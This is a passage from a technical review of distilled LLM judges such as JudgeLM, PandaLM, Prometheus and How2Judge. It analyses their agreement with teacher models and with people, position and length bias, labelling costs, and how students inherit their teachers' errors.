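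Zhu and colleagues added three techniques to the basic training. The first, swap augmentation, adds a copy of a training sample with the answers and their scores exchanged. PandaLM's swap filter discards pairs on which the teacher's verdict changes with the order of the answers, whereas swap augmentation keeps every pair and trains the student to give the same verdict in both orders. Swap augmentation needs no extra calls to the teacher, GPT-4, but some of the swapped labels differ from those GPT-4 would have given. GPT-4's verdict stayed the same in both orders on 85.8% of test pairs, so if the training pairs are similar, about one in seven swapped labels differs in this way.

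Reference support gives both GPT-4 and the student a reference answer to judge by, which helps when the student doesn't know the relevant facts. Reference drop removes the reference from a random part of the training samples and uses the judgments GPT-4 made without one, so the student learns to judge with or without a reference.

The next table shows how each technique affected the 7B student with 3,500 training samples. The last two columns split the pairs on which a swap changed the verdict by whether the change favoured the first or second position.

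| Training | Reference at test time | Agreement with GPT-4 | Consistency | Favours first | Favours second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | 75.9% | 73.5% | 19.8% | 6.7% |
| Swap augmentation | No | 76.5% | 78.9% | 15.3% | 5.8% |
| Basic | Yes | 73.1% | 67.8% | 29.4% | 2.8% |
| References | Yes | 80.2% | 81.2% | 11.6% | 7.2% |
| References | No | 75.7% | 73.4% | 20.9% | 5.7% |
| Reference drop | No | 76.9% | 77.1% | 17.3% | 5.6% |
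| Reference drop | Yes | 80.4% | 81.2% | 11.5% | 7.3% |
| Explanation before scores | No | 75.5% | 74.4% | 15.1% | 10.6% |

Swap augmentation barely changed agreement, but it made the student about as consistent as one trained on 10,000 samples without it. References helped more, if the student had trained with them. A student trained without references did worse when given one, and favoured the first position on 29% of pairs. This format bias appears to be mostly one-sided, because the student trained with references did almost exactly as well as the basic student when tested without them, although Zhu and colleagues describe the bias as working in both directions. Reference drop matched or slightly beat the specialised students in both formats, so a developer would not need a separate judge for each.

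They also varied the number of samples and the student's size, using the basic training without references. Each cell shows agreement with GPT-4, then consistency.

| Training samples | 7B | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 75.9% / 73.5% | 80.6% / 78.9% | 85.4% / 85.2% |
| 10,000 | 78.9% / 78.3% | 83.2% / 81.9% | 87.5% / 86.4% |
| 30,000 | 81.4% / 80.9% | 84.4% / 83.0% | 88.8% / 87.3% |
| 100,000 | 83.7% / 82.6% | 85.9% / 83.0% | 90.1% / 87.9% |

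The student's size affected its agreement with GPT-4 more than the amount of training data did. The 33B student trained on 3,500 samples agreed with GPT-4 more often than the 7B student trained on 100,000. At four cents a label, the 33B student's labels would cost $140, compared with $4,000 for the 7B student's. The 33B judge costs more to run, though, because it took 15 minutes to judge the 5,000 test pairs, while the 7B judge took three on the same machine. Extra data had diminishing returns, and going from 3,500 samples to 100,000 removed only 27% to 32% of each student's disagreements with GPT-4.

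The three techniques look less helpful at full scale. With 100,000 samples and no reference at test time, the 7B student trained with all three agreed with GPT-4 on 81.1% of pairs, down from 83.7% with basic training. The 33B student's agreement fell from 90.1% to 89.0%, while its consistency rose from 87.9% to 91.4%. The paper's headline figure of over 90% agreement therefore comes from the basic version, without the techniques the paper recommends. One likely reason for the drop is that some of GPT-4's verdicts depend on the order of the answers. A basic student can gain agreement by copying that dependence, which swap augmentation discourages. If so, the student with lower agreement may be the better judge, and agreement with GPT-4 is a poor way to choose between them.

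### Auto-J and Prometheus

*Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter judge meant to handle many kinds of task, work under different evaluation protocols and explain its judgments. According to *Self-Judge* (2024), Auto-J's teacher was GPT-4, and Auto-J outputs a written critique as well as a score.

*Prometheus* (2023) grades one answer at a time against a criterion the user supplies. Its input contains the instruction, the answer, a reference answer that deserves full marks, and a rubric describing what each score from 1 to 5 means. The prompt tells the model to apply the rubric strictly, "not evaluating in general". PandaLM learned one fixed mixture of criteria from GPT-3.5, whereas a Prometheus user can write different rubrics for politeness and factual accuracy. But the user has to write the rubric and find a good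 reference answer for every question. Prometheus also writes its feedback before the score, so the feedback can affect the score.

### Whether explanations improve the verdict

Wang and colleagues concluded that the reasons and reference answers in PandaLM's training data helped the model learn the task, because its accuracy fell from 59.26% to 47.25% when they trained it on verdicts alone. But a judge that always picks the second response also scores 47.25%, so the model trained on verdicts alone may be giving nearly the same answer every time.

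The other published figures for the run fit a near-collapse. Its precision was 45.05% and its F1 was 31.52%. Its recall equals its accuracy, which suggests that these are averages weighted by how common each label is. On that assumption, the following verdicts would reproduce all four figures:

| Verdict | Times given | Times right |
|---|---|---|
| Second better | 985 | 465 |
| First better | 13 | 7 |
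| Tie | 1 | 0 |

This is a reconstruction from rounded averages, and other combinations might fit as well. It also assumes each pair was scored in only one order. Under the paper's usual rule for conflicting verdicts, a student that always chose the second position would have had every pair counted as a tie and scored 10.5%.

Even if the student did collapse, one failed training run doesn't show that a student needs explanations to learn to judge. The run may have failed because its settings suited longer outputs, and Huang and colleagues later found that classifiers trained without explanations did about as well.

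PandaLM writes its reason after the verdict, so explanations could only have helped it during training, by changing the weights that produce the verdict. An explanation written first could also affect the verdict when the model is used. Zhu and colleagues tested this with the 7B student and 3,500 samples (last row of the ablation table). Agreement with GPT-4 was 75.5% with the explanation first and 75.9% with the scores first, a difference within the sampling error for 5,000 pairs. Consistency was about one point higher with the explanation first, which they take as a sign that explaining first reduces position bias. But the student still changed its verdict on 25.6% of pairs, compared with 26.6% with the scores first. The larger difference is that those changes favoured the two positions more evenly.

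The test is small and uses a student that is weak by current standards. The explanations may also have been the wrong kind. In the printed sample, GPT-4's explanation refers to "the low score", so GPT-4 wrote it to justify a score it had already given. If the explanation-first student trained on the same texts in a different order, it learned to write justifications, which may help less than working through the question before deciding. Still, a developer using JudgeLM's recipe has a strong practical reason to put scores first, because agreement is the same and the judge runs about 16 times faster when it can skip the explanation.

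### What a current distilled judge costs

How2Judge's explanation determines its verdict. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) built it to check step-by-step instructions for critical failures, meaning faults serious enough to stop someone from reaching the goal. The judge receives the goal, a list of resources, a reference procedure and the procedure to be checked. It lists every critical failure it finds and the steps involved, and the procedure passes only if the list is empty. In one example, the goal is to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment. The generated procedure fails because it omits the reference procedure's 30-day wait for the co-owners to respond.

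Chang and colleagues trained Qwen 3 8B to reproduce GPT-5's pass-or-fail judgments of procedures. They collected 72,920 judgments of procedures from 14 generators, which ranged from unfinished versions of a one-billion-parameter model to GPT-5. They ran GPT-5 twice on each example and kept only those that got the same label both times. Like the swap filter, this removes inconsistent labels, but the inconsistency comes from chance rather than answer order, because GPT-5 judged one answer at a time. They trained the student for three passes through the data in batches of 64, or about 3,400 updates. The trained model, How2Judge, matched GPT-5's label on 90.5% of a human-labelled test set.

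Chang and colleagues put the cost of judging 7,000 procedures with GPT-5 at around $15, or about a fifth of a cent each. At that price, 72,920 labels would cost about $156. Running GPT-5 twice on every example would double this to about $312, and replacing any examples discarded for conflicting labels would add to it. JudgeLM's labels cost almost 20 times as much each in 2023, although the tasks and prompt lengths differ.

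Distillation saves money once the judge has made enough judgments to repay its fixed costs. The number needed is

N = F / (c_T − c_S),

where F is the cost of the labels and training, and c_T and c_S are the costs of one judgment by the teacher and by the student. If training and running the student were free, N would simply equal the number of teacher judgments bought, whatever their price. That gives about 73,000 judgments if GPT-5 labels each example once and 146,000 if it labels each one twice, or roughly 10 and 21 runs of the 7,000-item benchmark.

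Computing costs raise the number of judgments needed to break even. Suppose that training takes 100 dollars of rented processor time and that each of the student's judgments costs a tenth as much as GPT-5's. With double labelling, F is then about 412 dollars and the saving per judgment is 0.19 cents, so the student recovers its cost after about 214,000 judgments, or 31 runs of the benchmark. If training cost 1,000 dollars, it would take about 680,000 judgments. With a cheaper teacher, the training cost takes more judgments to recover, because label prices and the teacher's running costs fall but the training cost stays the same.

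A laboratory that tests a few finished models a year might therefore never recover the cost, while one that tests every checkpoint of several training runs could recover it within weeks. Chang and colleagues also used How2Judge to score outputs during reinforcement learning, in runs of 1,000 steps. One such run would reach 146,000 judgments if it scored 146 outputs per step.

Human annotation was the largest reported expense in building the judge. Chang and colleagues paid $3,600 to have three annotators label 200 examples, more than ten times the cost of GPT-5's labels. They used the human labels to check both GPT-5 and How2Judge, so a developer who kept GPT-5 as the judge would need to pay for them too.

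## Agreement with the teacher and agreement with people

Three agreement rates describe a distilled judge: student–teacher, teacher–human and student–human. Papers sometimes present one as if it were another. A developer who wants the judge to stand in for people needs to know the student–human rate. Student–teacher agreement is much cheaper to measure, because the teacher can label as many test pairs as the developer can pay for.

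### What two of the rates imply about the third

Suppose every verdict is either "first better" or "second better". Write a for student–teacher agreement, b for teacher–human agreement and c for student–human agreement. A student that copied the teacher perfectly would agree with people at the teacher's rate, b. An imperfect student departs from the teacher on a share 1 − a of the pairs. Where the teacher disagreed with people, a departure puts the student on people's side, since there is only one other verdict to give. Where the teacher agreed with people, a departure creates a new disagreement. If x is the share of all pairs on which the student departs from a teacher that disagreed with people, then

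c = b + x − (1 − a − x) = a + b − 1 + 2x.

The overlap x can't exceed 1 − a or 1 − b, and it can't be less than zero or less than 1 − a − b. Putting those extremes into the formula gives the limits

|a + b − 1| ≤ c ≤ 1 − |a − b|.

If the student agrees with the teacher on a fraction a = 0.90 of pairs, and the teacher agrees with people on a fraction b = 0.80, then out of 100 pairs the student disagrees with the teacher on 10 and the teacher disagrees with people on 20.

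| Where the student's 10 departures fall | Student–human agreement |
|---|---|
| All on pairs where the teacher agreed with people | 70% |
| Independently of the teacher's errors (8 where it agreed with people, 2 where it didn't) | 74% |
| All on pairs where the teacher disagreed with people | 90% |

A student with 90% student–teacher agreement may match people up to ten points more or less often than its teacher does. As a rises towards 1, both limits approach the teacher's 80% agreement with people, so better copying brings the student to the teacher's level whether it started above or below.

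When ties are allowed, there are three possible verdicts, so the student and people can both disagree with the teacher and still disagree with each other. The upper limit on agreement between the student and people stays the same, and the lower limit becomes a + b − 1, or zero if that is negative.

### Where How2Judge departs from GPT-5

Chang and colleagues compared How2Judge, its teacher GPT-5, and the majority of three human annotators on the same 200 procedures. How2Judge agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% of them, GPT-5 agreed with the human majority on 83.0%, and How2Judge agreed with the human majority on 80.5%. The first two rates alone would allow the third to be anything from 73.5% to 92.5%, with 76.7% expected if the two sets of disagreements were independent.

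Each verdict was either pass or fail, so the overlap in errors can be calculated exactly from the percentages. GPT-5 disagreed with the human majority on 34 procedures, and How2Judge disagreed with GPT-5 on 19. In 7 of those 19, How2Judge agreed with the human majority and GPT-5 did not. In the other 12, only GPT-5 agreed with the majority. How2Judge therefore disagreed with the human majority on 34 − 7 + 12 = 39 procedures.

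A test scored only against GPT-5's labels would have counted 19 errors for How2Judge, including seven verdicts that people agreed with. It would have missed the 27 errors that How2Judge shares with GPT-5.

The sample is too small to show that the student is worse than its teacher. The student made 12 errors that the teacher did not and corrected 7 of the teacher's errors, and 19 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 36% of the time.

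Whether How2Judge is as good as a person depends on which measure of human agreement is used. When Chang and colleagues compared each annotator with the other two, agreement ranged from 84.7% to 88.5%, so How2Judge falls four to eight points short. They also report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does but works for more than two annotators. The majority found failures in about half the procedures, so chance agreement was about 50%, and the reported alpha of 0.593 means that any two annotators agreed on roughly 80% of procedures. By that standard How2Judge does as well as a person, although matching a majority is easier than matching one individual, because a majority vote removes some individual errors.

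After early pilots produced an alpha of only 0.273, Chang and colleagues rewrote the training materials, gave candidates a qualification test and kept the three who best understood the task. "Agreement with people" here therefore means agreement with three people trained to apply a particular definition of failure, who were far from a random sample.

### JudgeLM's comparison with human agreement

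Zhu and colleagues claim in their abstract that JudgeLM's agreement with its teacher, GPT-4, exceeds 90% and "even surpasses human-to-human agreement". A footnote gives the human-to-human figure as 82%, from MT-Bench.

| | JudgeLM | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Who is compared | JudgeLM-33B and GPT-4 | Pairs of human experts |
| Questions | 5,000 from the same sources as the training data | Second halves of 80 two-part questions |
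| Ties | Counted | Excluded |
| Agreement | 90.06% | 82% |

With ties counted, Zheng and colleagues found only 67% agreement between experts on the same second-half questions, so treating ties the same way in both figures would favour JudgeLM even more. The comparison still wouldn't support the claim, because the 90% measures how well a model can predict GPT-4 after training on 100,000 of its verdicts, while the 82% measures how often people agree with one another. A model trained this way may match GPT-4 more often than people match one another without being a better judge of answers.

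If GPT-4 matched people as often on JudgeLM's questions as on MT-Bench (66% with ties counted), then with 90% student–teacher agreement, student–human agreement could be anywhere from 56% to 76%. Huang and colleagues later tested the smallest JudgeLM on MT-Bench, where it matched the human labels 48.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4. This is a hard test for a 7B student trained on single-turn questions, but it uses the benchmark that the 82% figure came from.

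Zhu and colleagues also re-annotated their validation set to align it with human preferences. After GPT-4 had labelled each pair, the researchers gave their own verdicts without seeing GPT-4's, then compared the two sets to check the verdicts, scores and reasons. This blind labelling checks the quality of the data, and it could have produced a human-labelled test set of 5,000 pairs. But the main results still use GPT-4's annotations as the ground truth, so the 90% measures the student's agreement with its teacher. The paper does not report how many labels the researchers changed or how they settled disagreements.

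A small table in the appendix comes much closer to the comparison needed to support the abstract, using one human annotator's labels as the ground truth. JudgeLM-33B agreed with that annotator on 90.7% of pairs, more often than its teacher, GPT-4 (84.5%), or a second annotator (79.8%). This evidence is thin because the ground truth comes from one annotator, probably one of the researchers, and the paper doesn't give the number of pairs tested.

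It is also unclear whether the annotator's labels were made before or after the comparison with GPT-4's, which could matter a good deal. When experts in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgment. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Labels that people revise after seeing a model's judgment will overstate how often they originally agreed with it.

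Some evaluations still mix human and model labels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper's agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model, a weakness it acknowledges.

### What Prometheus learned to predict

Prometheus, the student that grades answers from 1 to 5 against a rubric, appears to beat GPT-4 on a test that GPT-4 labelled. Huang and colleagues report a Pearson correlation with the test labels of 0.864 for Prometheus and 0.742 for GPT-4. Pearson correlation is 1 when two sets of scores have a perfect rising linear relation and 0 when they have no linear relation. It differs from agreement, because a judge that graded every answer exactly one point too low would have a correlation of 1 and an agreement of zero.

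They give the GPT-4 version as gpt-4-1106, which is newer than GPT-4-0613, the version that made the test. However, their GPT-4 figures are identical to those that *Prometheus* gives for GPT-4-0613 on both halves of the test, so they probably took them from there. If so, the comparison is odder than it looks, because GPT-4-0613 predicted its own labels less well than its student did.

The explanation is that the test labels are target scores, not grades GPT-4 gave to finished answers. Prometheus's developers gave GPT-4 an instruction, a rubric and a target score, asked it to write an answer that would earn that score, and used the target as the label. If GPT-4 is asked for an answer that deserves a 2 for formality but writes one that deserves a 3, the label is still 2. When GPT-4 later grades that answer without knowing the target, it may well give it a 3, and the test counts that as an error.

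Prometheus was trained on 100,000 answers that GPT-4 wrote to aim for a given score, with 20,000 answers for each score. It could learn what GPT-4's writing looks like when GPT-4 is aiming for a 2, whether or not the answer deserves a 2. It learned to predict the score GPT-4 was aiming for, which is related to the score GPT-4 would give as a judge but isn't the same.

GPT-4-0613 did grade the answers on three other tests, where they came from other chatbots. The order reverses on these tests. GPT-4-0613's own column there shows the correlation between its grades from two separate runs.

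| Test | Origin of the label | Prometheus-13B | GPT-4-0613 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench, rubrics seen in training | Target score for the writer | 0.861 | 0.742 |
| Feedback Bench, new rubrics | Target score for the writer | 0.860 | 0.743 |
| Vicuna Bench | GPT-4's grade | 0.466 | 0.925 |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4's grade | 0.473 | 0.952 |
| Flask Eval | GPT-4's grade | 0.467 | 0.835 |

These tests differ in their questions as well as in the origin of their labels. The questions on the last three are shorter and less detailed than those Prometheus was trained on, and its developers suggest that this caused the drop. Both differences may contribute, and the published results don't separate their effects.

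Two other results support the idea that the student picked up traces of how GPT-4 wrote the answers. A 7B version of Prometheus was trained without the rubric, which states what to grade. On the new rubrics, its scores still had a correlation of 0.745 with the labels, as high as GPT-4's when GPT-4 was given the rubric. It did still see a reference answer, and removing that instead of the rubric lowered the correlation to 0.626. Huang and colleagues trained three different students on Prometheus's data, including a classifier 20 times smaller than the other two. The students' scores had correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 with one another but only about 0.63 with GPT-4's, so they had learned nearly the same way of grading, and it differed from GPT-4's.

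The Prometheus paper also compared the model's scores directly with those of human graders, and found a correlation of 0.897 for Prometheus and 0.882 for GPT-4. Comparing a judge with people is the right kind of test, but this one had only 45 items, none of them on coding or maths. With so few items, the 95% interval around 0.897 runs from about 0.82 to 0.94, so the test can't show which judge agrees more with people. On 221 pairs of answers that people had labelled for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the same answer as people 88.7% of the time and Prometheus 79.2%. Prometheus had no reference answer for these pairs and had to compare the answers by grading each one separately, which its training had not prepared it for.

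### Measuring student–human agreement directly

To measure a student judge's agreement with people directly, a developer can draw a random sample of the pairs the judge will be used on, have people label them without seeing any model's verdict, and count how often the student's verdicts match their labels. At least two people should label each pair to show how often people agree with each other, because no judge could reliably match labels that people chose at random on close calls.

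The sample used to measure agreement needs the same mix of generators as the intended use. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people, excluding ties, rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models of very different quality. A developer could raise a judge's agreement score by 20 points by including weaker generators.

The sampling error in measured agreement shrinks as people label more pairs. If the true agreement is c and people label n independent pairs, the measured agreement will be within 1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n) of c about 95% of the time. For 500 pairs and a true agreement of 80%, this is 1.96 × √(0.16/500) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points either way.

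| Pairs labelled by people | Margin of error at 80% agreement |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points |
| 200 | ±5.5 points |
| 500 | ±3.5 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points |
| 6,100 | ±1.0 point |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. Several pairs built from the same question provide less information than the same number of pairs from separate questions, because one error in interpreting the question may cause the judge to get them all wrong.

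Comparing how often the student and the teacher agree with people takes fewer human labels if both judge the same pairs, because pairs on which they give the same verdict don't affect the difference. If they agree on 90% of 500 pairs, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.8 points, compared with 5 points if each judged a separate sample. If the verdicts don't allow ties, people need to label only the 50 or so disputed pairs to show which judge agrees with them more often. The developer would still need human labels on a random sample to learn how good either judge is overall.

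Chang and colleagues paid $18 per procedure, and at that rate labels for 500 cases would cost $9,000. A developer might hope that a good judge would make most of those labels unnecessary.

### How many human labels a judge can save

A judge that agrees closely with people can still overestimate or underestimate the share of a new model's answers that are good. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, showed that a judge with 90% agreement can score one model ten points too high and another ten points too low. In the worst case, then, it can reliably rank only models that differ by more than 20 points. They argue that leading models often differ by a few points at most, so guaranteeing the correct ranking would require over 99% agreement for every model tested.

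The usual remedy is to correct the judge with a small set of human labels. Say the judge passes 74% of 10,000 answers. People grade another 200 answers, chosen at random, and pass 70% of them, while the judge passes 76% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate is six points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate of the model's pass rate is 74 − 6 = 68%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, is right on average however bad the judge is. But the correction comes from only 200 answers, and more verdicts from the judge don't make it more precise.

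Dorner and colleagues proved how much such methods can save. With a refinement that gives the judge less weight when it is less informative, n human labels plus unlimited judge verdicts are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

human labels alone, where ρ is the Pearson correlation between people's marks and the judge's. No other unbiased method can do better with the same data. They then proved that ρ² is at most one half whenever 0.5 ≤ c ≤ g, where c is the judge's agreement with people and g is the share of the new model's answers that are good. So when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, it can at most double the value of the human labels, or cut the number needed by half.

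Take a model whose answers are good 90% of the time, and three judges that each agree with people on 90% of them.

| Judge | Value of each human label | Labels needed to match 500 without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fails every bad answer and one in nine good ones | 1.80 | 278 |
| Errs on 10% of good answers and 10% of bad ones | 1.64 | 305 |
| Passes everything | 1.00 | 500 |

The judge that passes everything agrees with people on nine answers out of ten and is worthless.

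The result assumes that each answer is simply good or bad, that people's marks are the truth, and that the answers people mark are a random sample. It also assumes that the estimate is unbiased and that the method can't use a question's content to work out where the judge is reliable. The condition c ≤ g compares the ability to mark answers with the ability to write them, so it is a fair definition of "no better than the model" only where the two are about equally hard. Dorner and colleagues accept that the savings could be larger where marking is much easier, or where plenty of data exists to train a specialised judge. If the judge makes half as many errors as the model, for example, the limit rises from two to four.

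In their experiments, the savings were usually well below the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the savings factor exceeded two only when the strongest models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. With GPT-4 judging MT-Bench, it stayed below two for every model. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no marks helped somewhat, but not enough to exceed two for models as strong as the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* proposes another correction, which builds the rates at which the judge passes good and bad answers into the estimate. This could save labels if the developer already knew those rates and they also held for the new model.

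How2Judge does not meet the strict condition, because it agrees with people 80.5% of the time, while even the best models in Chang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs passed only about half the time. The formula with ρ still applies. The published agreement rates for procedures with and without failures imply that the human majority's marks have a correlation of 0.61 with How2Judge's and 0.66 with GPT-5's. If the 200 procedures are typical of the model being tested, a developer could get the precision of 500 human-checked procedures by having people check about 314 and adding How2Judge's marks, or about 282 with GPT-5's. If a judge errs equally often in both directions and the cases are evenly balanced, ρ is 2c − 1, where c is the judge's agreement with people, so halving the number of human labels would take about 85% agreement.

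## Which of the teacher's errors the student learns

A student judge trained by a teacher that gets 80% of its labels right can be more or less accurate than the teacher, depending on whether the student can predict the teacher's mistakes from the question and the two answers. The student learns the mistakes that follow a pattern and averages out the rest.

### Random and systematic errors

Take a group of similar pairs and leave ties aside. Let p be the share on which people prefer the first answer. Suppose the teacher gives people's verdict except on a random share r, where it gives the opposite one. The share of pairs that the teacher labels "first better" is

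p′ = (1 − r)p + r(1 − p),

which rearranges to

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2r)(p − ½).

If the teacher flips fewer than half of people's preference labels at random, its most likely label for a pair of answers is still the one most people would give. For example, if people always prefer the first answer and the teacher flips 20% of the labels, 80% of the student's training labels are "first better". The student's best strategy is to answer "first better" every time, which makes it more accurate than its teacher.

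Noise slows learning because it multiplies the margin by 1 − 2r, so the student needs about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many examples to detect it. The student needs 2.8 times as many when r is 20%, and 25 times as many when r is 40%.

When ties are allowed, it also matters which wrong label the teacher gives. A teacher that labels 55% of clear wins as ties will train a student to label all of them as ties. On PandaLM's test set, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each called about three times as many ties as people did.

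The equation applies to each group of pairs separately, so the student learns the teacher's errors in any group where the teacher is wrong more than half the time. In an invented example with 1,000 pairs, two teachers are each right on 82% of them. One errs at random, and the other tends to prefer longer answers. The students have unlimited data and always make the best guess.

| | Random errors | Length preference |
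|---|---|---|
| Teacher right, longer answer better (800 pairs) | 82% | 95% |
| Teacher right, shorter answer better (200 pairs) | 82% | 30% |
| Teacher right overall | 82% | 82% |
| Student right overall | 100% | 80% |
| Student agrees with teacher | 82% | 90% |

The second teacher prefers the longer answer on 70% of the pairs where the shorter one is better. Its student prefers the longer answer on all of these pairs, because that best predicts the teacher's labels. The student with the worse judgment agrees with its teacher more often than the other student does with its own, so a developer who selected a student by this agreement would choose the wrong one.

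Experiments outside judging have found a similar exaggeration. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers that mixed the majority views of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in proportions from 0% to 100%. On questions the training had covered, the models sided with the larger group more often than the training answers did. The effect remained when Liu and colleagues used the models' full probabilities, so it can't come only from always choosing the most likely answer. The effect mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

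Whether an error counts as random also depends on the student. Any student can detect length, so any student can learn a preference for longer answers. If the teacher mislabels answers about a rare drug because it has learned something false about the drug, a small student that has learned nothing about the drug can't predict those errors, so they act as noise in its training. A larger student might learn them.

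### What the swap filter removes and keeps

PandaLM's swap filter, which discards pairs on which the teacher's verdict changes with the order, works well against one kind of systematic error. Suppose the teacher adds up three things: how much better answer A is than answer B (q), how much longer it is (ℓ, with weight λ), and a bonus b for whichever answer comes first. It then prefers A

- when A comes first, if q + λℓ + b > 0;
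- when A comes second, if q + λℓ − b > 0.

The two verdicts conflict when q + λℓ lies between −b and b, and the filter discards exactly those pairs. The remaining labels depend only on the sign of q + λℓ, so the length preference still affects them but the position bonus does not.

Suppose the teacher's position bias, b, is 1 point. If A is better by 2 points but the teacher gives B 4 points for its extra length, A's net advantage is −2. That is larger than the position bias, so the teacher prefers B in both orders and the filter keeps the wrong label. If the teacher gives B only 1.5 points for length, A's net advantage is 0.5, so the teacher's preference changes with the order and the filter discards the pair. That pair could have taught the student that a better answer can win despite being shorter.

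The filter also removes many random errors, but systematic errors can then make up a larger share of those that remain. Suppose the length-biased teacher from the earlier example judges every pair twice, and its two verdicts are independent.

| | Pairs kept | Wrong labels before | Wrong labels after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer better | 724 of 800 | 5% | 0.3% |
| Shorter answer better | 116 of 200 | 70% | 84% |
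| All pairs | 840 of 1,000 | 18% | 12% |

The labels are more accurate overall, but they are more consistently wrong on pairs where the shorter answer is better. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would miss this.

Wang and colleagues discarded 70% of their samples using both the filter and hand-written rules for dropping invalid GPT-3.5 outputs. The share whose labels depended on order is therefore uncertain, but it is at most 70%.

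A student can still be sensitive to answer order after its training labels have been filtered. None of PandaLM-7B's training labels depended on order, but when Zhu and colleagues swapped the answers in JudgeLM's test set, its verdict stayed the same on 74.8% of pairs. The figure for GPT-3.5 was 68.9%. One likely reason for PandaLM-7B's remaining sensitivity is that its training data contained few close cases. It may also have kept some position bias from LLaMA, the model it started from.

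### Reducing position bias below the teacher's

JudgeLM-33B is more consistent than its teacher, GPT-4. For the pairs on which each judge changed its verdict, the next table shows how often the change favoured each position.

| Judge | Consistency | Favours first | Favours second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.82% | 6.10% | 8.10% |
| JudgeLM-33B, basic training | 87.93% | 6.85% | 5.22% |
| JudgeLM-33B, all three techniques | 91.36% | 5.55% | 3.09% |

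The basic student was trained on labels that included GPT-4's order-dependent verdicts, but it was still 2.1 points more consistent than GPT-4. When GPT-4's verdicts changed with the answer order, they favoured the two positions almost equally, so their effect on training is much like that of random noise. Swap augmentation and the two reference techniques together raised the student's consistency by another 3.4 points.

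The final student's small remaining position bias did not come from GPT-4, which favoured the second position by a net 2.0 points while the student favoured the first by 2.5. The basic 7B student, trained on the same number of samples, favoured the first by 7.2 points. A student judge can therefore have biases that its teacher lacks, and filtering the teacher's labels won't remove them.

Position bias is unusually easy to correct because a judge should prefer the same answer when the two swap places, and a developer can train for this without knowing which answer is better. There is no similar rule for length, because a longer answer is sometimes better for containing more. Training a judge to ignore length would therefore also make it wrong on some comparisons it had judged correctly.

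### Students that beat their teachers on human labels

Zhu and colleagues report that JudgeLM-33B matched people's labels on 75.18% of PandaLM's test pairs, compared with 66.47% for GPT-4, and conclude that a student can outperform its teacher. They took the GPT-4 figure from the PandaLM paper. Huang and colleagues later tested a newer version, GPT-4-1106, on the same 999 pairs and found that it matched 75.78%. That is six more pairs than JudgeLM-33B, a difference well within the sampling error.

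The scores of other judges also differ between papers.

| Judge | Wang and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | 59.3% | – | 69.0% |
| JudgeLM-7B | – | 65.1% | 68.2% |
| JudgeLM-33B | – | 75.2% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.0% | – | 64.4% |
| GPT-4 | 66.5% | – | 75.8% |

PandaLM-7B scored 9.7 points higher in the last paper than in the first, although Huang and colleagues tested the released model. Differences in testing alone can therefore produce a gap as large as JudgeLM-33B's 8.7-point lead over GPT-4.

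The treatment of ties is a likely cause of the gap. Wang and colleagues counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the answers were swapped, and at least 225 of GPT-4's 335 errors were ties on pairs where people chose a winner. At most one of two conflicting verdicts can match the human label, so scoring a single order would correct at most half of the conflicting pairs on average. GPT-4 changed its verdict on 14.2% of JudgeLM's pairs. If it did the same on PandaLM's, scoring a single order could raise its score by up to seven points, most of the gap. For PandaLM-7B, the same calculation gives up to 12.6 points, enough to explain its whole gain. But Huang and colleagues do not specify whether they scored one order or two.

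GPT-4's score also depends on the prompt. GPT-4-1106 scored 77.1% when Huang and colleagues had it explain its reasoning first, and 64.9% when they put worked examples in the prompt. The effect of the model version is unknown, because none of the three papers tests two versions of GPT-4 with the same prompt and tie rule. The papers therefore don't establish whether JudgeLM-33B is a better judge than the version of GPT-4 that trained it.

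Huang and colleagues' students allow a fairer comparison, because one team tested students and teacher on the same set. The team fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on PandaLM's training data, which carries GPT-3.5's labels, and its choices matched people's on 72.4% of the test pairs, compared with 64.4% for GPT-3.5. Even DeBERTa, a classifier one-twentieth the size of Vicuna-7B, reached 72.3% after the same training. The analysis of random errors predicts that students trained on filtered labels will outperform their teacher, as these did. However, GPT-3.5 rose to 70.7% with examples in its prompt, which reduced Vicuna's lead from 80 pairs to 17. The GPT-3.5 version the team tested was also newer than the one that wrote the labels, and the test answers came from the same five generators as the students' training data.

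A test on answers to questions about images shows the same pattern. JudgeLM-33B agreed with people on 91.7% of the answers, compared with 86.7% for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reached 95.6% when its prompt included seven examples. A student can beat its teacher on a particular test when the teacher uses its default prompt, but a better prompt can often remove much or all of the difference.

### Preference leakage

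Judges can also favour answers from models trained on text by a related model, an effect that Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, named and measured. They distinguish three ways in which a judge can be related to the model that wrote the training text:

- the two are the same model;
- one inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its output;
- they belong to the same family, such as GPT.

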